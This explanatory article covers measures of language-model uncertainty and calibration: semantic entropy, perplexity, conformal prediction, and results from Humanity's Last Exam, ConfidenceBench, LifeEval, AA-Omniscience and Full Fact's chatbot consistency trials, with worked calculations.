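Software usually picks a model's words partly at random, so a gap in the model's knowledge can make its answer change when someone repeats the question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets the mutant protein KRAS G12C. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes named G12C as the target and sometimes G12D, a different mutation.

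Errors of this kind are called confabulations. They are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on something irrelevant, such as the random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws). Detecting confabulations takes repeated sampling but, unlike training a probe, requires no labeled answers.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues tested it much more widely in 2024.

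The software first samples several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten. They also sampled one answer at a low temperature, where the model nearly always picks the most probable token at each step. They treated this as the model's best answer and marked it right or wrong.

A second language model then sorts the ten answers into groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. For example, if the question asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. The software compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

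Finally, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the groups c.

Many commercial models don't expose token probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version in which P(c) is the share of samples in the group, and they found it works about as well.

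Suppose ten answers about sotorasib fall into three groups, with six answers naming KRAS G12C, three naming KRAS G12D and one naming an unrelated protein. The discrete version gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where nats are the units of entropy with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had meant the same thing, the result would have been zero. The entropy would still be 0.90 if G12D were the right answer, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups.

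Entropy over exact wordings would be misleading here. Sentences are rarely identical, so the ten answers might have ten different wordings, and their entropy would then be ln 10, or 2.30, whatever they meant:

| Ten answers, all worded differently | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| All ten mean the same | 2.30 | 0 |
| Groups of six, three and one | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| All ten mean different things | 2.30 | 2.30 |

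The chain rule for entropy explains the gap in the middle row. The total of 2.30 nats is the sum of 0.90 from differences in meaning and 1.40 from differences in wording among answers with the same meaning. Only the 0.90 is relevant to whether the answer is right.

The grouping step can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, though most people asking would probably accept either answer.

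Ten samples can also miss an answer that the model gives 10% of the time. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school mathematics. These are the average AUROC scores over all 30 combinations:

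| Method | What it needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples and a model to group them | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Ten samples and up to 20 labeled examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | Ten samples and their token probabilities | 0.691 |
| Probe of internal activations | 400 labeled examples and access to the model's internals | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The probe did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. P(True), in which the model judges whether its own answer is true, seemed to improve as models grew, so its disadvantage may be smaller for today's models.

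Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ in which facts they mention without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims and, for each claim, generated questions that it would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

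### Cheaper measures and newer comparisons

Sampling takes a lot of compute. The model has to respond 11 times to produce ten samples and the separate best answer. Grouping the ten samples takes 18 entailment checks if they all mean the same thing and up to 90 if they all differ. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers has to write a full chain of thought for each sample.

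Single-pass measures avoid this by using the token probabilities of one answer, which the model computes anyway. The best known is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ) ], summed over the answer's N tokens.

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 100%. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Other single-pass measures use the probability of the whole answer or of its least probable token.

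Perplexity also mixes wording with meaning. This matters less for short answers, which offer fewer ways to say the same thing.

Newer comparisons don't show that sampling is always worth the extra computation. Taparia and colleagues measured uncertainty from the random draw as semantic entropy over five answers. These scores predicted errors reasonably well for Llama 3 8B on trivia but were worse than guessing for Gemma 3 27B on mathematics. In Ou and colleagues' comparison, measures of agreement did best overall, but the best choice depended on the task.

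Single-pass scores depend on the prompt, so a sampling method can look much better than a single-pass method partly because the single-pass method had a poor prompt. In Kim and Kang's experiments, changing the prompt raised the average AUROC of token confidence by 0.19. That is about twice the lead semantic entropy had over its closest competitor in 2024, although the models and questions were different.

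Verbalized confidence needs only a few extra tokens and sometimes does better than either, as it did for a Qwen model on the incomplete questions in *Why Don't You Know?* On ordinary factual questions with short answers, semantic entropy is still a reasonable choice for someone who has no labeled data but has enough compute to generate the samples.

### Conformal prediction

A user can't tell from an entropy of 0.90 which answers are still plausible. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, returns a set of answers with a guarantee of how often such sets contain the right one.

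Suppose an operator wants the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. They collect 99 questions with known answers and sample the model repeatedly on each. Each question's score is the share of samples that did not give the right answer, and the 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new question, the software scores each possible answer by the share of samples that did not give it, and returns the answers that score at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8, an answer must appear in at least 20% of the samples, so the set for the sotorasib question would contain G12C and G12D but not the unrelated protein.

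The guarantee holds if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, because the score of its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer.

If an operator calibrates the cutoff on trivia and then uses it for medical questions, the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the questions are similar, the 90% is an average, so the set might contain the right answer 99% of the time on easy questions and much less often on hard ones. If the model never produces the right answer for ten or more of the 99 questions, the cutoff rises to 1 and the set has to include every possible answer.

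### Wrong in the same way every time

The most serious weakness of prediction uncertainty is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Gemma consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, so ten or even a thousand samples would form one group with an entropy of zero. An operator can also make the entropy zero for every question, without adding to the model's knowledge, by setting the software to always choose the most probable token.

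Consistent errors limit how well any method based on agreement can perform. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, with the same answer in every sample. Of its 30 errors, 20 change between samples and ten don't. Entropy separates the 20 unstable errors perfectly from the right answers, but the ten consistent errors tie with them. So

AUROC = (70 × 20 + ½ × 70 × 10) / (70 × 30) = 0.83.

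If half the errors were consistent, the score would be 0.75, and if all of them were, it would be 0.5, no better than chance.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't catch errors a model has learned from false training data, or systematic failures of reasoning. But semantic entropy still beat the probe, which could in principle detect other kinds of mistakes too, so they argue that confabulations are a principal type of error.

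That argument isn't very strong, because a simple probe trained on 400 examples may just be a weak detector. The test conditions probably also increased the share of confabulations. Some question sets come with passages containing the answers, and Farquhar and colleagues left these out to make the questions harder and induce confabulations. Models that can look things up may make a different mix of errors.

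Changing something other than the random seed can expose some consistent errors. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method to rephrased questions, as a form of cross-examination. In Gao and colleagues' example, paraphrasing the question undermined GPT-3's wrong answer about Jay-Z's age. Comparing models from different developers can also help if they don't make the same error.

An answer that appears in six of ten samples doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of being right. How well calibrated the agreement rate is depends partly on whether the model is a base model or has had post-training.

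### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Even the strongest models of late 2026 don't always give the same answer to an easy question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests whether models get such questions right every time. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

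The top five of the 18 models tested were right on 96 to 98% of single attempts. But when they had to answer every version in a family correctly on repeated attempts, they passed only 80.5 to 92.4% of the families, with an average of 85.8%. When one success was enough, all five scored 100%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the strict and lenient scores ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

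These scores give some indication of how many errors are consistent. Four attempts at each of four versions make 16 answers for each family. If a model got 3% of answers wrong at random, it would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The top five did much better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular families.

But some errors appear only on some attempts. If a model with 96% accuracy on single attempts always failed the same 4% of prompts, it would fail at most 16% of the families, since each family has four prompts. The least reliable of the top five failed 19.5% of families, so some of its answers must have changed from right to wrong between attempts. Sampling could flag those errors, but not the ones that recur on every attempt.

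The scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The best model failed at least once in about one in 13 families, on questions chosen because other models had failed on them. Rojas mistakenly describes this figure as the share of easy questions that the best model gets wrong.

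Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments used only text, so they don't show how well semantic entropy would detect these mistakes. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found similar trouble in agents, which often fail to repeat a success.

### The same question on different days

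For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its fact checkers then assessed by hand repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and only a handful of cases showed clear failures of consistency. In one, a model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

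The chatbots also sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Repeating a question might not reveal these errors, because a model can give the same outdated figure every time.

Besides random sampling, an answer can change from one day to the next because the company has updated the model or a web search has returned different pages. In an earlier trial by Full Fact (2026), which began in February, reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about viral claims just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. After publication, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window corrected itself. Chatbots often cited the new fact checks when they corrected an error, so these changes probably came from new information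 rather than chance.

Other errors persisted. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Full Fact lists six cases of errors after publication, and in five the chatbot repeated its original mistake. In the sixth, Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but said he was not the mayor.

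OpenAI and Google objected to how Full Fact ran this trial, which used the companies' developer interfaces instead of their consumer apps. Google also said the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. For these reasons, the trial is a poor guide to how often ordinary users see errors. Google said Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them on its website, but it ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it, so the fact checks may already have been online.

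## Humanity's Last Exam: rising accuracy and falling calibration error

Chatbot users usually see only the confidence a model states, not the source of its uncertainty. In their release reports, companies seldom say whether this stated confidence has become more reliable as models have improved. The public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* helps show this because it lists a calibration error beside almost every accuracy score.

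The data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, released the exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees, contributed questions. The final 2,500 questions cover dozens of subjects, and each has a short answer that software can check. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

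Models state a confidence with each answer, and another language model, o3-mini, grades the answers. The leaderboard gives the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error in percentage points, so an error of 80 means 0.80.

At launch, the models scored below 10% and had calibration errors above 80. In late 2026, the three most accurate entries on the leaderboard at Scale Labs, the company's benchmark site, score 54.8%, 46.5% and 46.4%, with calibration errors of 39, 20 and 51, respectively. The site also lists scores of up to 60.6% on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, but those aren't comparable with scores on the full exam.

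On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy has risen and calibration error has fallen. Some of the fall in calibration error may come from how the organizers chose the questions, and some from how the error is calculated, so the results may be weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that capability improves faster than calibration.

### How the choice of questions exaggerates overconfidence

A question could enter the exam only if several leading models of the time got it wrong or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and human reviewers chose the final questions from those.

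A filter like this can make a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 8,000 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. On an exam made up of only the 2,000 questions it missed, the model would have 0% accuracy at 80% confidence, a calibration error of 80 percentage points.

Newer models weren't used to filter the questions, but they probably still make some of the same mistakes as the older ones, so the effect is likely to fade over several generations. Calibration errors would then fall over time even if models didn't get any better at judging their answers.

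The errors that Zhai and colleagues found in the answer key also exaggerate overconfidence.

### A model that is always certain

A model that states 100% confidence every time has a calibration error of 100% minus its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 8% to 55%, its calibration error falls from 92% to 45%, although its confidence never changes.

The table compares this reference with real results. The figures for OpenAI's o1 and o3 come from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by Scale. The figures for the other named models come from the *Humanity's Last Exam* results of February 18, 2026, and the last three rows come from the late-2026 leaderboard.

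| Model or entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 | 9 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 | 9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| Late 2026, third place | 46.4% | 51 | 54 | 3 |
| Late 2026, second place | 46.5% | 20 | 54 | 34 |
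| Late 2026, first place | 54.8% | 39 | 45 | 6 |

The leading entry's calibration error is less than half of o1's. But it is only 6 points lower than that of an always-certain model with the same accuracy, while o1's was 9 points lower. By this comparison, the leader's error is lower than o1's because it gets more answers right.

The second-place entry is clearly different. Its average confidence is at most 66.5%, because the RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The third-place entry has almost the same accuracy but an error two and a half times as large, so accuracy doesn't determine calibration.

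On the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 7, 2025, the ten most accurate entries averaged 17.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 60. In late 2026, nine of the top ten entries had a published calibration error, and those nine averaged 43.0% accuracy and an error of 44. Accuracy rose by 25 points, while the error fell by 16. If the models had claimed certainty in every answer on both dates, the error would have fallen by the full 25 points, so higher accuracy could account for the entire 16-point fall.

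### Random numbers as a benchmark for confidence

The lowest calibration error in the table after the second-place entry's is o3's, at 34. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, this was much better than its predecessors' errors, and Han and colleagues investigated why. They kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Error with stated confidence | Error with random confidence |
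|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 55% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 93% | 83 | 45 |

Replacing the other three models' stated confidences with random numbers gave a much lower calibration error, and o3's own confidences were not significantly better than random ones. o3's confidences were spread almost evenly across the scale, and its high-confidence answers were not clearly more accurate than its low-confidence ones. When a model gets most exam questions wrong, stating lower confidence is enough to reduce its calibration error.

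The same test can be applied roughly to the late-2026 leaders. If confidence is random and evenly spread, and a is the model's accuracy, the expected RMS error is

√( 1/12 + (a − ½)² ).

The 1/12 is the variance of the random numbers, and the other term is the squared gap between their average, 50%, and the accuracy. The formula gives about 29 for all three leaders. Its results are four to six points higher than the random baselines Han and colleagues measured, so the practical figure may be closer to 25. Either way, random numbers would have a lower error than the confidence of the first- and third-place entries, which have errors of 39 and 51, but a higher error than that of the second-place entry.

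Even the model's calibration error of 20 doesn't show that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because it could have reached zero by stating its overall accuracy, 46.5%, as its confidence on every question. AUROC would measure this ability, but the leaderboard doesn't report it.

Han and colleagues also tested the four OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and all of them answered about 96 or 97% correctly. o1 and o3-mini stated 100% confidence on nearly every answer and had a calibration error of only 4. o3 had an average confidence of 84% and an error of 24. Its lower confidence increased its error on GSM8K, but had reduced it on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of its answers were wrong.

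The wording of the prompt also affected o3's calibration. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence scores, o3's calibration error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9, although it never gave the explanation. The other models' errors didn't change.

### How higher accuracy lowers the error

Most models aren't always certain, so the always-certain reference only approximates how accuracy affects them. Yang and colleagues derived a more general rule for expected calibration error (ECE) in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*.

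Let a be the model's accuracy, m₁ its average confidence on right answers and m₀ its average confidence on wrong ones. Its overall average confidence is then a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀. If the model is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps have the same sign, and the ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy:

ECE = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀ − a = m₀ − a(1 − m₁ + m₀).

Suppose a model's average confidence is 90% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. At 10% accuracy, its overall average confidence is 81%, which gives an ECE of 0.71. At 50% accuracy, its average confidence is 85% and its ECE is 0.35. The ECE has roughly halved, even though the model's average confidence in its wrong answers is still 80%.

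AUROC would not change in this example if the distributions of confidence on right and wrong answers stayed the same, because it doesn't depend on how many answers of each kind there are. It is therefore a helpful check when a more accurate model also has a lower calibration error.

Yang and colleagues present the formula as a limiting case. It doesn't apply exactly to the exam's RMS error, and real models seldom differ only in accuracy. But in 40 comparisons between pairs of open models, they found that the larger a model's lead in accuracy, the better calibrated it tended to look, with a correlation of −0.67 between the differences in accuracy and ECE.

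### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose three ways to compare two models' calibration while controlling for accuracy.

Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Both models have the same accuracy on these questions, so any difference in calibration must come from their confidence. In the experiments, a median of 78% of the questions remained, and never less than 55%.

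Distribution-aligned comparison keeps all the questions but changes how much each one counts. To lower a model's accuracy from a to a target t, each right answer gets a weight of t/a and each wrong answer a weight of (1 − t)/(1 − a). For example, to lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 50% on 100 questions, each of the 80 right answers counts as 0.625 and each of the 20 wrong ones as 2.5, so both groups have a total weight of 50.

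In a candidate-aligned comparison, both models answer each question, then both estimate how likely each of the two answers is to be correct. This can also show whether a model favors its own answers.

Reweighting can reverse which model looks better calibrated. Suppose a large model is right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 98% on right answers and 95% on wrong ones. A small model is right 50% of the time, with averages of 85% and 75%. If both are overconfident in every bin, the large model's ECE is 0.174 and the small model's is 0.30. After reweighting to 50% accuracy, the large model's ECE rises to 0.465, while the small model's stays at 0.30. The large model is very confident even when it is wrong, and its original ECE was lower only because it was wrong less often.

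Yang and colleagues looked for such reversals on five question sets, using stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples. They compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model family. Controlling for accuracy changed which model was better calibrated in 0 to 53% of cases, depending on the confidence method, the calibration score and the type of comparison. Where the rate is around 50%, the ordinary score is no better than chance at predicting which model will be better calibrated at equal accuracy.

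Models with thinking switched on or set high were also compared with the same models with it off or low. The winner changed in up to 65% of cases. With stated confidence, it changed in up to 60% of distribution-aligned comparisons and up to 50% of instance-aligned ones. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning therefore comes from better answers rather than better self-assessment.

Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points of each other. They also depended on the questions. In half of the comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, none of the three methods changed which model had the lower ECE, compared with only about a fifth on TriviaQA.

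These methods have a weakness, because a good forecaster should be more confident if it is right more often. Suppose a large model always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while a small one always states 60% and is right 50% of the time. The large model is perfectly calibrated, and the small one has an ECE of 0.10. After reweighting to 50% accuracy, the large model's ECE rises to 0.30, while the small model's stays at 0.10. The large model is still the better choice for a user who wants answers given with 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time.

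A reversal therefore doesn't prove that the original winner was badly calibrated. Ordinary ECE measures how well a model's confidence matched its results on a set of questions, which may be what a user cares about. It is weaker evidence of which model better recognizes its own mistakes.

One of Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models was better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart despite being less accurate, so higher accuracy doesn't explain every earlier result in favor of reasoning.

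### Confidence that hardly changes with size

Yang and colleagues' formula assumes that confidence stays the same as accuracy improves. Small models come surprisingly close to this. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each answered multiple-choice questions with a letter and a confidence score. These are some results from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The average confidence here is accuracy plus ECE, which is exact if the models are overconfident in every bin:

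| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 94% | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 95% | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 96% | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 83% | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 98% | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 94% | 0.655 |

Calibration error fell by 90% from the smallest Gemma model to the largest, while average confidence rose by about two points. AUROC stayed close to chance. The 12B model looks well calibrated because its accuracy has risen almost to the level of confidence that even the 1B model stated.

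The Qwen models improved at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.522 to 0.655. That is still modest, and the gain is much less impressive than the fall in calibration error.

Shen also used TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include common misconceptions. On both question sets, every model's median stated confidence was between 80 and 100%. The 14B Qwen model's ECE was 0.129 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.023 on the science questions. A model that looks calibrated on one test can be overconfident on another where it makes more mistakes.

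Shen's models were all small and were prompted to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Larger models can vary their confidence more, as o3 did on *Humanity's Last Exam*, but some also state high confidence almost regardless of accuracy.

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, describe a similar pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. They gave four models 6,000 questions each:

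| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 |

These results can be explained without the psychological comparison. Three of the models had almost the same average stated confidence, so their calibration errors differ mainly because their accuracies differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was almost uncorrelated with whether its answers were right.

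Kimi K2's accuracy is also suspiciously low. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four possible endings to each passage would score about 25%. The software may have misread many of its answers. Some of the confidence scores look wrong too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 99.5 with a reported standard deviation of 16.1, but scores between 0 and 100 with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 7. The study is therefore weak evidence about Kimi K2 in particular.

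### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found the same pattern in language models. In a preregistered study of 11 models, confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest were underconfident.

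The effect can arise without any bias towards overconfidence. Suppose a model's average confidence matches its accuracy at 70%, but moves only half a point for each point that accuracy changes. If the model scores 90% on a test, its average confidence is 80%, so it is underconfident by 10 points. If it scores 10%, its average confidence is 40%, so it is overconfident by 30 points.

In Han and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1 and o3 became less confident on harder questions, but their confidence fell far less than their accuracy. Between GSM8K and *Humanity's Last Exam*, o1's accuracy fell by 88 points and its average confidence by 7. For o3, accuracy fell by 76 points and confidence by 29.

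The exam was extremely hard for the models of early 2025 and is less hard for those of late 2026. A model whose confidence responds weakly to difficulty will therefore become less overconfident on the exam as it improves, just as it would be less overconfident on an easier exam.

To measure the effect precisely, the study introduced a test called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model estimates their age at death and the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. United States life tables provide the true probability. The age at death of a man who has reached 80 is easy to predict to within 20 years, but almost anyone's is hard to predict to within one year. On the one-year questions, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while their estimates had a 9.6% chance of being right.

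LifeEval comes close to controlling for accuracy by design. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, and most of the models came within four points of that. Their confidence differed much more:

| Models | Score | Average confidence | ECE | Hard–easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models, average | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models, average | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
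| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |

The slope measures how quickly overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as accuracy does, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 stated nearly the same confidence at every level of difficulty.

Higher accuracy can't explain the reasoning models' lower calibration error here, because their scores were nearly the same as the chat models'. This is good evidence that some models state better probabilities than others. But LifeEval is an unusual test of self-knowledge, because a model can estimate the probability from information about life expectancy without detecting a gap in its knowledge or a mistake in its reasoning. Some of the chat models were also much older and smaller, so reasoning may not explain the whole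 difference.

### ConfidenceBench

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) found better calibration in larger commercial models. In the test, 15 models answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each. The set had 50 questions of each type: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that are practically impossible to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

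The benchmark uses the Brier score. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, while five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser.

Within each generation, the larger model had the better (lower) score. Anthropic's Opus models beat its Sonnet models at each release, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did far better than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. Flash-Lite also did worse than the previous generation of Gemini models, despite being newer. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

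The Brier score also tends to improve with accuracy, so the larger models' lead could partly come from answering more questions correctly. We can check this by comparing each score with a(1 − a), the best score a model with accuracy a could get by stating the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so its best score with constant confidence would have been 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 is lower, and therefore better, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

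Because the test mixes different kinds of questions, a model can get a good score by stating high confidence on calculations and 25% on unknowable facts, even if it can't tell which of its calculations are wrong. The models did default to 25% on unknowable questions, although they guessed right considerably more than 25% of the time.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost as good as the best models. The volunteer's reported accuracy was only 70.5%, and at that accuracy, stating the same confidence on every question would score 0.208 at best. Relative to that reference, the volunteer's confidence was therefore much more informative than Gemini's. One person is a small sample, and the volunteer's scores on the four question types average 66%, not 70.5%, but the comparison holds with either figure.

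The volunteer could also distinguish right from wrong answers within each question type. The volunteer's score was well below 0.157, the score from stating the right average confidence for each type. The same calculation for the models would help show how much of their success came from recognizing the type of question.

Some models that did well on ConfidenceBench were poorly calibrated on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of ConfidenceBench question, but on the exam it had an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 46, almost certainly from overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, but its calibration error on the exam was only 4 points lower than it would have been if the model had claimed to be certain of every answer.

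## AA-Omniscience: knowledge and the habit of guessing

Users who don't see a confidence score with each answer depend on the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that measures how often models guess instead.

### How the test scores a guess

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Software based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). For example, it narrowed a question about a contract law case by adding that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020.

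Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is wrong, and saying that the figure would need checking counts as abstaining. A response that admits ignorance and then suggests possibilities also counts as abstaining.

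If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, the scores are

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, 2 partially right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 18. Its index is 20 and its accuracy is 50%. Its hallucination rate is 60%, because it gave a wrong answer to 30 of the 50 questions it didn't get fully right.

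Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score. This index adds a point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, so a guess with probability q of being right scores 2q − 1 on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower this threshold from one-half to one-third.

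A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the paper. Even the model that abstained most often attempted 42% of the questions.

### Larger models knew more but didn't always guess less

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in the paper, at 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. The scores are low partly because the question-writing process checked that the questions were hard for leading models, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a model is wrong half the time on ordinary questions.

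Among models with publicly available weights, accuracy rose with the total number of parameters, which would make sense if larger models can store more facts. But larger models didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B had a better index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51% (Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). One of Nvidia's models, with 9 billion parameters, also had a better index than some larger models.

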